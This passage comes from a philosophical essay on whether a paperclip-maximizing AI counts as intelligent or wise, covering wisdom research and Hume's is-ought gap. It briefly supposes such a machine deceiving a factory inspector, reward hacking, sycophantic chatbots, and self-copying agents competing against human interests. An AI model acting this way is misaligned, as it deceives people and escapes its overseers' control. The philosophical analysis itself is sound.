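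This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that maximizes w, because the machine may exploit whatever the formula leaves out. It matters less for judging paperclips, since nobody needs an exact figure to think that a universe of paperclips is worth less than a working hospital. But the definition still takes that rough judgement of worth for granted.

### One number or two

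Multiplying competence by worth loses information. A second machine that also wants as many paperclips as possible but can barely bend a wire might have a competence of 0.01. It would score 0, just like the first machine, although the first might destroy the world and the second is harmless. Reporting the two numbers separately, as (0.95, 0) and (0.01, 0), preserves that difference. It also limits the effect of disagreements about worth, since the fanatic and the doctor's friends can still agree that the first machine's competence is 0.95 and the doctor's is 0.4.

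If c is how fully an agent achieves its goal, and w(g) is how good it would be to achieve that goal, then their product is roughly how much good the agent does. This is closer to a measure of the agent's contribution to the world than of its mind.

The score isn't a very good measure of contribution either, because it can't go below 0. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass might get the same 0 as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, though he harms nobody. Allowing negative worths would fix this. If turning everything into paperclips is worth −1, the able machine scores −0.95 and the feeble one −0.01. But then a machine with a bad goal would score lower whenever it got better at planning, and it would be strange to call that becoming less intelligent. The score would make sense as a measure of how much people should fear the machine.

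Like the pluralists about intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) objects to reducing even competence to one number, since any weighting of goals and environments would be arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under Model X and something very different under Model Y, which is about as plausible. And if skill at one kind of task is a poor predictor of skill at another, a single score loses a huge amount of information. If this is right, the machine's 0.95 was a doubtful summary of its competence even before it was multiplied by anything else.

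Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that one bizarre failure in an able system shows only a blind spot. An image classifier may label thousands of pictures correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics take such errors as proof that the system understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody calls humans unintelligent because optical illusions fool them. Someone who calls the paperclip maximizer stupid could be treating its goal as a blind spot of this kind in a very able mind. But this comparison makes the charge of stupidity look stronger than it is, because the classifier gets a fact wrong and the paperclip maximizer need not be wrong about any fact.

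### What psychologists mean by wisdom

A standard for goals fits more naturally into a definition of wisdom than of intelligence, since few people would call somebody wise for pursuing a terrible goal efficiently. In July 2019, after a survey of scientists in the field, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their disagreements about the concept. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues described the resulting "common wisdom model" in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020).

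*Wisdom in the digital age* summarizes the model as having two parts, moral aspirations and "perspectival metacognition". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the perspectival kind includes balancing different viewpoints, knowing the limits of one's knowledge and considering several perspectives in a way that suits the situation.

A paperclip maximizer could excel at perspectival metacognition. Knowing the limits of its knowledge would keep it from wasting steel on plans that won't work, and seeing a factory inspector's point of view would help it deceive her. Confidence tricksters are often good at seeing other people's points of view too. So the model excludes the machine only through its second part, the premise that wisdom requires moral aspirations.

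The support for that premise comes from the survey of how researchers understand and measure wisdom. The survey is good evidence of what they mean by the word, and other people probably mean something similar, but it can't show that the aspirations are correct. Similarly, a survey of astrologers could establish what "ascendant" means without showing that anybody's ascendant affects their life. The premise about morality may be far better founded than astrology, but it would need support beyond evidence of how people use the word "wisdom".

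An older definition of wisdom doesn't exclude the machine. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, the first comprehensive research programme on wisdom used the Berlin Wisdom Model, which defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult issues of human life. On this model, a wise person knows a great deal about life and how to handle it, understands that people's values and circumstances shape their outlook, and recognizes how uncertain life is. A superintelligence could know all this better than any human, and give excellent advice about grief, while still planning to turn people into paperclips.

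Someone might object that a test of wisdom should look at behaviour as well as advice. Glück (2020) makes this point about herself in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*. After more than twenty years of studying wisdom, she can respond to someone's difficult problem in a way that would probably score as wise, but in family conflicts and long meetings she yells and slams doors, or at least would like to. She thinks the common model describes wise reasoning very well, especially in the laboratory, but may leave out some of what wise behaviour requires.

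Glück has decent values but sometimes loses her temper, whereas the paperclip maximizer could have perfect self-control and still behave wisely only as long as doing so got it steel.

*Practical wisdom*, a concept that goes back to Aristotle, is meant to connect thought with action. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes it as noticing what is ethically relevant in a situation, thinking of various ways to respond and being able to carry out the morally best one. If this is read strictly as a list of abilities, the machine also qualifies, because it could do all these things if that were its goal. Aristotle avoided this problem by distinguishing practical wisdom from cleverness. A clever person can achieve whatever goal he has set himself, but a practically wise one also needs a good goal, which Aristotle thought came from virtue. This is very close to reporting c and w separately,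 and it likewise requires somebody to say which goals are good.

### Wise machines

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, presented the common model as a foundation for studying the role of wisdom in AI. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Grossmann and several well-known computer scientists, treats metacognition as central to building wise AI.

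Metacognition would make many machines safer. A medical system that noticed when a case was beyond its competence could ask a doctor instead of guessing. But this makes the system safer only because its goal is already acceptable. A paperclip maximizer that checked its own reasoning would make fewer mistakes about paperclips, which might make it harder to stop. Metacognition could exclude the maximizer only if thinking carefully about a goal were enough to show that it was bad.

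*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) has a broader list of requirements. It attributes the failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to a lack of "governed reasoning" and not to a lack of intelligence. A model may repeat popular associations because they are common in its training data, or agree with users because people reward agreement. Without lasting memory, it can't learn why its earlier reasoning failed. The remedy has several parts:

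- Temporal wisdom requires lasting memory, a record of failures and something like regret.
- Relational wisdom means asking whether the person making a request is the only one it will affect.
- Ruin wisdom means asking whether an action can be undone before deleting, publishing or sending anything.

A paperclip maximizer would have good reasons to adopt most of this. It would remember its failures and regret them, in the sense of avoiding whatever had left it with fewer paperclips. It would be careful about irreversible steps for the same reason, but would readily take one it never expected to want to reverse, such as dismantling the Earth. It might also consider who else an action would affect, since they might resist.

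Relational wisdom excludes the machine only if the answer to that question has to matter in its own right. A designer could build this in by making the system refuse plans that harm third parties, and that might be an excellent idea. But the designer would then be supplying the premise that harm to other people matters. The machine would follow that premise because she built it to, not because good reasoning had led it to the premise.

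### Values that evolution built in

Heylighen argues that "evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden", because organisms developed the ability to think to survive and reproduce. With this argument, he tries to avoid adding values to intelligence from outside. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so an animal that spits out a bitter berry is acting on a value that protects it from poison. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject a dangerous action before natural selection can eliminate the animal that takes it. Evolution added more of them, from pain and fear to abstract beliefs and social norms. They don't form a single utility function, and they often conflict, as when a hungry person also wants to lose weight.

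Heylighen thinks any intelligence that has to deal with the real world needs values like these, so his argument would also apply to paperclip maximizers, which, unlike animals, didn't evolve. His reason is the frame problem, AI researchers' name for the difficulty that there are always too many possibilities to examine. He estimates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, different ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10^2000 ways, and the real world is far less restricted than either example. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything, and it uses values to decide what is worth noticing.

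He concludes that a mind with one rigid goal couldn't be very intelligent. A paperclip maximizer that wanted to eliminate every obstacle would never finish planning, however much computing power it had. It would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, as well as how its precautions interacted. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings in rust.

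This argument assumes that an agent can't tell what is relevant unless it has many values that don't depend on its final goal. If the argument worked, it would show that nobody could build the maximizer, which would be a stronger result than giving the maximizer a low score.

Chess programs cast doubt on that premise. They judge positions by features such as the safety of the king instead of examining 4 × 10^88 games, and people or learning algorithms select those features because they help to win. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can make a search manageable, but says they tend to work only for particular kinds of problem. This is true of chess rules, which wouldn't help anyone run a steelworks. But a paperclip maximizer could learn other rules for steelworks, banking and politics. It would need thousands of them, and it could keep each one because it led to more paperclips.

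Heylighen's own account of evolution suggests how this could happen. The vicarious selectors are varied and sometimes conflict, but he describes them all as stand-ins for fitness. Fear and hunger serve an animal's fitness without the animal thinking about it, and a machine's interest in rust could help it make paperclips in the same way. Some of its rules would conflict in unusual situations, and it would sometimes make mistakes, but it would only need better plans than its opponents to be dangerous.

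An agent can also have values without having good ones. On Heylighen's definition, a paperclip maximizer has a value because it systematically prefers more paperclips. Organisms have values that help them survive, but those values may be very bad for others. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive to dominate, and evolution shaped a tapeworm's preferences as much as a nurse's. So even if intelligence must include values, it doesn't follow that it must include concern for anyone else.

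Heylighen also thinks language models pick up human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from the same texts. If asked to design a system that maximized paperclip production, such a model would suggest machinery and materials. It wouldn't suggest feeding the factory with human flesh, since nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation, "except perhaps" the commentaries on Bostrom's example. This is a reason to expect decent suggestions from a model that imitates what people write, but a weaker one when developers also reward the system for results. Heylighen describes "reward hacking", in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designers intended, and he accepts that imposing a strict utility function on a language model would invite it.

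He ends with a warning that further limits his conclusion. If people let AI agents copy themselves and compete, selection could give the agents values that conflict with human ones, starting perhaps with a need for electricity that people also need. Such agents would be intelligent by his standards, and their intelligence would be value-laden.

### Intelligence that forms its own goals

Perhaps the trouble with the paperclip maximizer is that it never chose its goal. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticize Legg and Hutter's definition because it starts with a goal already in place. They argue that setting a goal means setting a problem, and that general intelligence begins before problem-solving, with working out which problems to solve. They also reject getting around this objection by giving an agent a universal goal that includes all the others, because whatever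 it did to achieve some of them would interfere with the rest.

They propose to treat intelligence as a process in which agents and their goals take shape together. Their example of how values form is a market where sellers at first ask very different prices for the same thing. As buyers and sellers learn what others are paying, the prices converge, although nobody set the final price beforehand. They think an agent's values similarly start out vague and conflicting, then settle through interaction. Once stable, these values help make the agent what it is, and they resist change.

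On this view, fully general intelligence includes forming and revising goals, so a machine built with a permanent goal would count as a limited kind of intelligence. Many people would agree that a mind lacks something if it can ask how to make paperclips but can never ask whether to make them.

But this standard applies to how the machine holds its goal, not to what the goal is. A machine permanently devoted to curing diseases would be just as limited as one permanently devoted to making paperclips. A machine that switched from paperclips to staples, and then to drawing pins, would rate higher than both. An agent that forms its own goals also may not form good ones. Weinbaum and Veitas say that a cell that mutates and becomes cancerous can be as stable as a healthy cell. A process like theirs could settle on paperclips, and the resulting values would then resist change.

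Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a formula for intelligence that combines two properties of a group of interacting parts. Integration is how strongly the parts' states depend on one another, compared with how strongly they depend on the surroundings. Operational complexity is how many distinct behaviours the group can produce. Weinbaum and Veitas call a crowd of completely independent parts "stupid". If the parts are so closely integrated that they all do the same thing, the group is redundant and has no interesting behaviour. They say intelligence needs some of both properties, but leave open exactly how to combine them.

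This gives "stupid" a definite meaning unrelated to ordinary competence at a given task, but it doesn't identify the paperclip maximizer as stupid while the machine is still working. The maximizer's mines, laboratories and factories, each doing its own work and responding to the others, would presumably score well on both properties, so the measure might rate the machine as highly intelligent until it had turned the universe into paperclips. The finished paperclips would score badly because they do very little.

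### Is the dispute only about a word?

If nobody can find a neutral reason to prefer one definition, the two sides may just be using "intelligence" differently. A simple way to find out is to have them restate their claims without the word. If they keep arguing, they disagree about more than the word. Two people arguing about whether a tomato is a fruit, for example, will usually stop if one has to say "the part of a plant that holds the seeds" and the other "something sweet to eat after dinner".

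"Skill" can be defined as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and "sense" as skill combined with final goals that are worth having. Skill may involve norms of its own, since predicting well requires respect for evidence. With these definitions, Bostrom and the people who call the paperclip maximizer stupid can agree that it has enormous skill and no sense. That ends one argument between them, and neither side has to change its mind about what the machine would do.

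The new words also expose a bad argument that the old one concealed:

- Companies are trying to build a superintelligence.
- Nothing superintelligent could have a goal as stupid as maximizing paperclips.
- So the companies won't build a paperclip maximizer.

The first line is about skill, which is what the companies know how to test and improve. The second is true by definition if it is about sense, but then nothing follows about what the companies will build. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, taking one thing for two because it has two names. Wisdom research has had trouble with both, and Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*, address them in replying to their critics. (The philosophers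 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accuse the standard argument for fearing superintelligence of a similar slide between two senses of "intelligence".)

Other disagreements remain after the words are changed, such as whether great skill brings good sense with it. Armstrong thinks it doesn't have to, but most people seem to expect that it will. That expectation can't come only from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", because participants still held it when Myers and Everett told them to think only of skill.

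The clearest case is the last study, in which 365 people in the UK read about either a man or an AI of very low intelligence that a breakthrough made superintelligent. Myers and Everett asked how the breakthrough would affect other traits, and participants answered on a slider from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). They could have left it at 0. On average, they expected the agent to become better at understanding and explaining morality, which is reasonable, but also more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The average expected increase in motivation was about 0.9 standard deviations for both the man and the AI.

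The same participants who expected the newly superintelligent AI to be more trustworthy also expected it to be more dangerous, by about half a standard deviation, so they weren't simply assuming that all good things go together. Results on danger varied between studies, and in some of them intelligence made no difference to how dangerous an AI seemed. Myers and Everett suggest that people think a more able AI could do more harm but would be less inclined to.

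An earlier study with 739 participants used the broader, everyday definition of intelligence. In that study, the man took a pill that raised his intelligence to a superhuman level, and the AI had a breakthrough in machine learning. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the man's morality rose by only 0.22 points, while the AI's rose by 0.89 points more than the man's. Making the agent more moral also raised ratings of its intelligence, by 0.55 points for the man and about 1 point for the AI. Myers and Everett note that in other researchers' studies, by contrast, participants tended to see humans with technologically enhanced minds as less moral. So people's expectations may depend a good deal on how an agent became intelligent.

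Participants may have read the narrow definition and then slipped back into the ordinary meaning, as people often do with technical terms. But if they followed the instructions, they believe that an agent with more skill would probably have better goals. That is a belief about the world that could be false, and no definition can settle it. It also makes word choice matter in practice, because a company that advertises its system's "intelligence" may lead customers to expect good intentions too, even if it has measured only skill.

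Another disagreement that remains is over which goals are worth having. Two philosophers might watch a paperclip maximizer that has read every book on ethics and can predict exactly what people will say about its plans. They agree that it is immensely skilled, and neither wants the plans to go ahead. One says the machine has overlooked something, because paperclips aren't worth what it would sacrifice for them. The other says it has overlooked nothing and merely wants something that people don't. Better words for skill and sense won't settle this, because the philosophers disagree about whether the machine could be wrong about w(g).

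## What the gap between 'is' and 'ought' shows

The philosopher who thinks the paperclip maximizer has overlooked something could make the ambitious claim that the facts it already knows imply that it ought to stop, and that it has failed to draw this conclusion. Its goal would then involve a mistake in reasoning, like holding two contradictory beliefs. People usually answer, citing Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

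### Hume's two claims

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality start by proving that God exists or describing human life, then move without warning from "is" to "ought". He thought "ought" expressed "some new relation or affirmation", and that these writers should explain how they deduced it from something entirely different. Philosophers often call the is–ought gap "Hume's law".

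Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume also claimed that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can't condemn a passion, his word for a desire or emotion. A man can work out by reasoning that his glass contains poison, but he won't put it down unless he minds dying. Hume thought a passion can't be false because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. At most, people can call it unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. This was his reason for the remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

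The claim about passions would imply that the paperclip maximizer is not irrational, while the claim about "ought" only rules out one way of arguing that it is. A philosopher can accept either claim without the other.

Samuel Clarke, a rationalist of the generation before Hume, treated some moral truths as basic, like the axioms of geometry. Someone who shares this view can agree that no "ought" follows from an "is", because her own proofs start from an "ought". She can also hold that any rational mind that understood the axioms would be moved by them, which Hume denied. Someone else might think that "wrong" means "causing needless suffering", so that whether an act is wrong follows from the facts by definition. He could still agree with Hume that reason alone, without passions, doesn't move people to act, and expect a torturer to work out that torture is wrong and continue anyway.

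Pigden argues in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose* that Hume aimed his remarks about "ought" fairly narrowly, at the many philosophers who believed they could prove morality as Euclid proved geometry. One of them, John Locke, gave as an example of a certain moral truth that where there is no property there is no injustice. Hume replied that this only unpacks a definition of injustice as the violation of property. On Pigden's reading, Hume argued that a provable moral truth would have to be self-evident or follow from something self-evident. The only self-evident moral truths are trivial ones like Locke's, and no others follow from non-moral truths, so nobody can prove a nontrivial moral truth. If that is right, a superintelligence couldn't prove one either.

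Hume also noticed when an argument's premises already contained a norm. William Wollaston had argued that wrongdoing consists in deceit, so a man who sleeps with someone else's wife does wrong by suggesting that she is his own. As Pigden explains it, Hume objected that the affair suggests this only to people who already think that men ought not to sleep with other men's wives.

### Prior's dilemma

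Turning the oceans into paperclips would kill everyone, but it doesn't follow by logic alone that nobody ought to do it. That conclusion does follow if we add a bridge premise, such as "nobody ought to do what would kill everyone". According to Hume's law, any argument from facts to an "ought" needs a premise of this kind.

Stated so simply, the law is false. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with some very odd examples, one of which Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book with that title, sets out as a dilemma. Let F be the fact that the English drink a lot of tea, and let O be the claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (Prior was a New Zealander.) One argument runs:

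- F.
- Therefore, F or O.

The other runs:

- Not F.
- F or O.
- Therefore, O.

Both arguments are valid by elementary logic. If "F or O" is normative, the first derives an "ought" from an "is". If it is descriptive, the second does, because "not F" is also descriptive and O is normative. So one of them is a counterexample to the law either way.

This wouldn't persuade anyone that New Zealanders ought to be shot. A woman who believes "F or O" only because she believes F can't use the second argument, which requires her to deny F. If she does deny F, she needs another ground for believing "F or O", and it is hard to see what else that could be but a view about whom people ought to shoot. Still, anyone who cites Hume's law as a truth of logic needs a version of it that is true.

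The easiest repair is to class sentences like "F or O" as mixed and restrict the law to unmixed sentences. The philosophers Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proposed a version of this in 2010. Peter Vranas objected that their law then covered too little. To get from "not F" to O, one would naturally add a normative premise, such as "if not F, then O". But that premise is logically equivalent to "F or O", so "F or O" should count as normative too.

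Pigden had already tried a different repair in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989). The first argument stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs", so the "ought" in its conclusion is idle. Pigden proved that any "ought" in the conclusion of a valid argument is idle in this way if it doesn't also appear in the premises. His proof doesn't work if "ought" is itself a logical word, like "not" or "all", and some logicians treat it as one.

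### Changing the norms and keeping the facts

Russell compares Hume's law with a much less controversial rule, that nobody can deduce a universal claim from particular ones, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2022) and at greater length in *Barriers to entailment* (2023). For example, "these three paperclips are steel" doesn't entail "all paperclips are steel". Prior's trick works here too. "This clip is steel" entails "either this clip is steel or all clips are", and one can ask whether that sentence is particular or universal. Nobody concludes from this that facts about three paperclips could prove something about all paperclips. The sensible response is to state the rule more carefully, which Russell does by asking why it holds.

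Adding something to the world can make a universal claim false, but not a particular one. If every paperclip is steel and someone makes a plastic one, "all paperclips are steel" becomes false, while "these three paperclips are steel" stays true.

A change in the norms can make a true normative claim false. Russell represents this with a collection of possible worlds, some of which count as "superb" because everything in them is as it ought to be. "X ought to happen" is true if X happens in every superb world. We can change which worlds are superb without changing anything else about them. A sentence is normative if, in some situation, such a change would turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise.

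Her theorem is that descriptive premises don't entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that it stays true however the norms change. Without that guarantee, there is a situation in which the premises are true but some change in the norms would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true because they are descriptive, but the conclusion is false, so the argument isn't valid.

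Prior's disjunction shows how this works.

| Do the English drink a lot of tea (F)? | Ought all New Zealanders to be shot (O)? | "F or O" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True |
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | True |
| No | No | False |

Changing the norms can move the world between the first two rows or between the last two, but it can't change how much tea the English drink. "F or O" is normative because moving from the third row to the fourth makes it false. Prior's first argument has F as its premise, which restricts it to the top two rows. The conclusion is true in both of those rows whatever the norms are, so the argument falls under the exception. The third row is the only one where both premises of his second argument are true. A change in the norms would make one of them false, so together the premises are normative, and the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from purely factual premises.

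The exception also covers a more serious counterexample, which George Mavrodes put forward in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If so, the fact that nobody can make infinitely many paperclips entails that nobody is obliged to. Russell accepts this as a valid step from a fact to a normative conclusion, and her theorem allows it because no change in the norms could make the impossible obligatory. But such conclusions don't help an agent choose between possible goals. If it could build either a hospital or a paperclip factory, changing the norms can change which it ought to build, so no set of descriptive facts entails the answer.

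The barrier also applies to arguments defending the maximizer. Russell shows that the negation of a normative sentence is also normative, so "it isn't wrong" is no easier to deduce from facts than "it is wrong". Someone who argues that the universe is only atoms, so turning it into paperclips must be fine, has also left out a premise.

Some philosophers have concluded from Hume's law that moral claims don't state facts at all. R. M. Hare thought that they contain a kind of command, and that this explains why they don't follow from descriptions. Pigden objects that nobody draws such a conclusion from the other barriers. Claims about the future don't follow logically from claims about the past, but there are still facts about the future. He offers a simpler explanation in his paper on Hume's purpose. A valid argument can't conclude anything substantial about a subject its premises don't mention.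 For example, premises that don't mention hedgehogs don't yield interesting conclusions about them, but that is no reason to doubt that hedgehogs exist.

### Searle's promise

Logical validity doesn't depend on what most words mean. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" isn't valid by its form alone, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. But nobody who understands the word "bachelor" would reject the inference about Fritz. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden therefore distinguishes between the claim that logic alone can't derive an "ought" from an "is" and the stronger claim that logic can't do so even with the help of definitions. Russell's theorem supports the first claim. The best-known challenge to the second is Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964).

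Searle starts with some words that a man called Jones says to a man called Smith, and he reaches an "ought" in four steps.

| Line | What Searle relies on to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars" | Observation |
| 2. Jones has promised to pay | How English works, and the fact that Jones is awake, serious, not acting in a play and so on |
| 3. Jones has put himself under an obligation to pay | What promising is, by definition |
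| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay | Nothing has released him |
| 5. Jones ought to pay | By definition, people ought to do what they are obliged to do, other things being equal |

The step from line 1 to line 2 looks acceptable. A critic might object that "promise" is already an evaluative word. Searle can reply that line 2 follows from facts about what Jones said, what the words mean and the circumstances, so if line 2 is evaluative, he has derived an evaluative statement from facts even sooner than he claimed.

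The phrase "other things being equal" is more suspicious. Pigden reports that Judith and James Thomson argued that it hides a moral premise. Jones may have promised the same five dollars to somebody else, or he may have a relative who will starve without them. Saying that other things are equal means that no such fact makes it false that he ought to pay, which looks like a moral judgement. Searle answers that nobody has to make that judgement if there is in fact no reason against paying. He adds that the phrase could be moved into the conclusion, as "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks this second reply works. A conditional "ought" is still an "ought", and many ordinary moral rules have exceptions too.

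The derivation fails at line 3. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century radical, thought that promises create no obligations. He reasoned that Jones ought to do what he promised if it is just and ought not to if it is unjust, whether or not he promised. This view is eccentric, but Godwin plainly knew what a promise was. He only rejected a practice, whereas someone who said that some bachelors had wives would have misunderstood a word. So the obligation isn't part of the meaning of "promise" in the way having no wife is part of the meaning of "bachelor". Pigden finds this point in Hare's reply to Searle.

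Pigden illustrates the problem by comparing promising with duelling. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the code that gentlemen followed, the challenge obliged Winchilsea to apologize or fight. One could copy Searle's derivation line by line and conclude that he ought to have done one or the other. But many people at the time understood the code and still thought duelling was barbaric. The derivation shows only that, under the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have apologized or fought. Likewise, what Jones said implies only that, under the rules of promising, he ought to pay. This is a fact about the rules, so to conclude that he really ought to pay, one needs the further premise that people ought to follow them.

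Searle anticipated part of this. He distinguished the question of whether to have the institution of promising from the question, asked within that institution, of whether to keep promises. He said the second was as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. But if the question is empty because it takes the institution's rules for granted, the answer takes them for granted too. He later tried to block comparisons like the one with duelling by saying that obligations require consent, and that Winchilsea had never consented to be challenged. Pigden replies that people throughout history have thought themselves bound by duties they never agreed to, such as those of a subject to a king. Consent may not be enough to create an obligation, either. A gangster who has sworn to murder an informer agreed to the rules of his gang, but few people would say this gives him even a slight obligation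 to do it.

Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, still maintain that Searle's argument is not as bad as its critics claim. They stress his idea of constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. The rules of chess are the standard example. Without them there would be no such thing as check, so anyone who knows that a player is in check knows that he ought to get out of it. That does seem to be an "ought" that follows from the facts, but it applies to him only as a chess player, and he can always stop playing.

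A paperclip maximizer that had promised to pay its steel supplier would know that it had promised and that the rules of promising required it to pay, just as it would know the rules of chess. It would pay if a good reputation led to more paperclips. Otherwise, it might not pay, without having misunderstood anything about promises.

Other attempts to cross the gap start from purposes or wants. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that if a watch is inaccurate and uncomfortably heavy to carry, it follows that it is a bad watch. The inference works because a watch has a purpose. But if somebody built the maximizer to make paperclips, the same reasoning makes it an excellent machine. Wants are even less promising grounds for faulting it. *'Is' and 'Ought' and Rationality*, a forum post on the same problem, takes it as plausible that somebody who wants to eat an apple ought to eat one, other things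 being equal. By that principle, a machine that wants paperclips ought to make them, and a poisoner whose victim survives can say he ought to have used a bigger dose. Like Miles's standard for actions, this kind of "ought" applies only to means.

### Moore's open question

Searle might have chosen the wrong definition. If "good" could be defined in descriptive terms, that definition would bridge the gap much more directly. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that every such definition fails.

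If "good" meant "pleasant", asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" But a person can understand both words and still wonder whether the pleasure a sadist takes in his work is good, so the two words don't mean the same thing. Moore thought the same kind of question would always stay open for any natural property, meaning roughly the kind that the sciences study. He concluded that goodness is a simple, non-natural property that nobody can define.

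The test would also stop the paperclip fanatic from winning the argument by definition. If he defined "good" as "productive of paperclips", people could still ask whether it would be good to make paperclips.

One weakness of the argument is that a correct definition may not be obvious. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves long before anyone had defined "continuous" exactly, and a competent mathematician might have wondered whether the definition was right when she first saw it. So an open question is weak evidence even about what a word means.

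The more influential reply is that two words can differ in meaning and still name the same thing. A child who has never heard of chemistry can use the word "water" and, when told about H2O, can sensibly ask whether water is made of it. Her question is open, yet water is H2O. Chemists discovered this by investigating water, and couldn't have learned it by thinking about the word. In the same way, goodness might be a natural property even if "good" doesn't mean the same as any scientific term. *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* distinguishes moral words that no natural word can translate from moral properties that aren't natural. Moore's argument supports at most the existence of such words, but he drew a conclusion about the properties.

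The forum post about wants makes a mistake rather like Moore's. It argues that wanting an apple implies an "ought" while no state of a brain does, so wanting an apple can't be a state of the brain. But perhaps a description in terms of neurons only hides the connection, just as the child might not see from a chemical formula that H2O is good to drink. The post answers that people judge one another's rationality directly, much as they know their own pain by how it feels, and that such judgements would outweigh any scientific theory. That may be so, but it is an extra claim that the openness of the question doesn't establish.

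The comparison with water shows only that Moore's argument doesn't rule out goodness being a natural property. Chemists could point to the stuff in rivers and find out what it was made of. Someone who thinks that goodness is happiness, for example, has to explain how people could pick out goodness before investigating it. If they pick it out as "whatever is worth pursuing", they start with a normative idea and need a normative judgement to decide what fits it. Philosophers who identify goodness with a natural property have ways of dealing with this, but any identity they propose will itself be a bridge premise.

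The water example also removes an apparent conflict between Russell's theorem and a common belief about morality. Russell changes the norms while keeping the facts the same. Many moral realists think this could never really happen, because two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be equally right or wrong. Pigden points out that the theorem and the belief can both be correct. It may be necessarily true that an act that causes agony for no reason is wrong, but that isn't a truth of logic, just as it may be impossible for water not to be H2O even though logic alone can't show it.

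### A mind that knows every descriptive fact

Suppose the paperclip maximizer knows the position of every atom, what every animal feels and what every philosopher has written. It then knows that almost everybody thinks it ought to stop. But that is a descriptive fact about what people think, and the machine can't conclude from it by logic alone that it ought to stop. Logic wouldn't give it a new final goal either, because it could prove that it ought to stop without wanting to.

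It may still have missed a truth. Russell borrows a story from the philosopher David Lewis about two gods, a generous one and an angry one who throws thunderbolts. In her version, each god knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce which god he is, because everything he knows is equally true for the other. But the angry god could presumably find out who he is by noticing the thunderbolt in his hand. Being unable to deduce something from a very long list of facts therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to know, or no other way to know it.

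It is much harder to say whether anything in ethics corresponds to noticing the thunderbolt. Clarke would have said that some moral truths are self-evident. Others compare ethics with science, where people reach reasonable conclusions about the future that they can't deduce from the past. A sceptic can answer that events eventually show which predictions were right, while people who have thought about ethics all their lives still disagree and no experiment settles it. This is a serious objection to moral knowledge, but it rests on disagreement and the lack of tests, so someone could accept everything Hume and Russell say about logic and still reject the objection.

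We also can't infer from the gap how the machine would react to a normative truth. Hume thought that no belief reached by reason alone can motivate action, but that is a separate claim about reason and the passions. He also thought that moral judgements do motivate people, and he inferred that they aren't conclusions of reason. Motivational internalists think that sincerely judging an act right always brings some motivation to do it, and other philosophers disagree. Hume's law is compatible with either view, because it is about which sentences follow from which, not about how accepting them affects a mind.

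The philosopher who says the machine has overlooked something can't prove it from descriptive facts alone. She also needs at least one normative premise and a reason to think the machine ought to accept it. She may have a starting point, since a machine that predicts the world so well must already follow some standards about what to believe.

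## The norms already present in factual reasoning

A paperclip maximizer that can outwit people has to be good at predicting what they will do, so it must have some way of deciding what to believe. Somebody who wants a definition of intelligence that also covers goals can build an argument on this:

- Intelligence includes reasoning well about facts.
- Reasoning well about facts means meeting epistemic norms, which are standards for what one ought to believe.
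- Epistemic norms don't follow from descriptive facts, any more than norms about goals do.
- So a definition that admits epistemic norms but bars norms about goals needs a reason for treating them differently.

Bostrom accepts that intelligence includes reasoning about facts, since he counts skill at prediction as part of it. If the other premises are also true, he can't exclude goals from the definition just by saying that it should be free of norms.

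### A hundred sunrises

Suppose a traveller lands on another planet, sees its sun rise on each of the next 100 days, and knows nothing else about it. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another sunrise as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of days so far and s is the number of sunrises. That is 101/102, or about 99%. The rule assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

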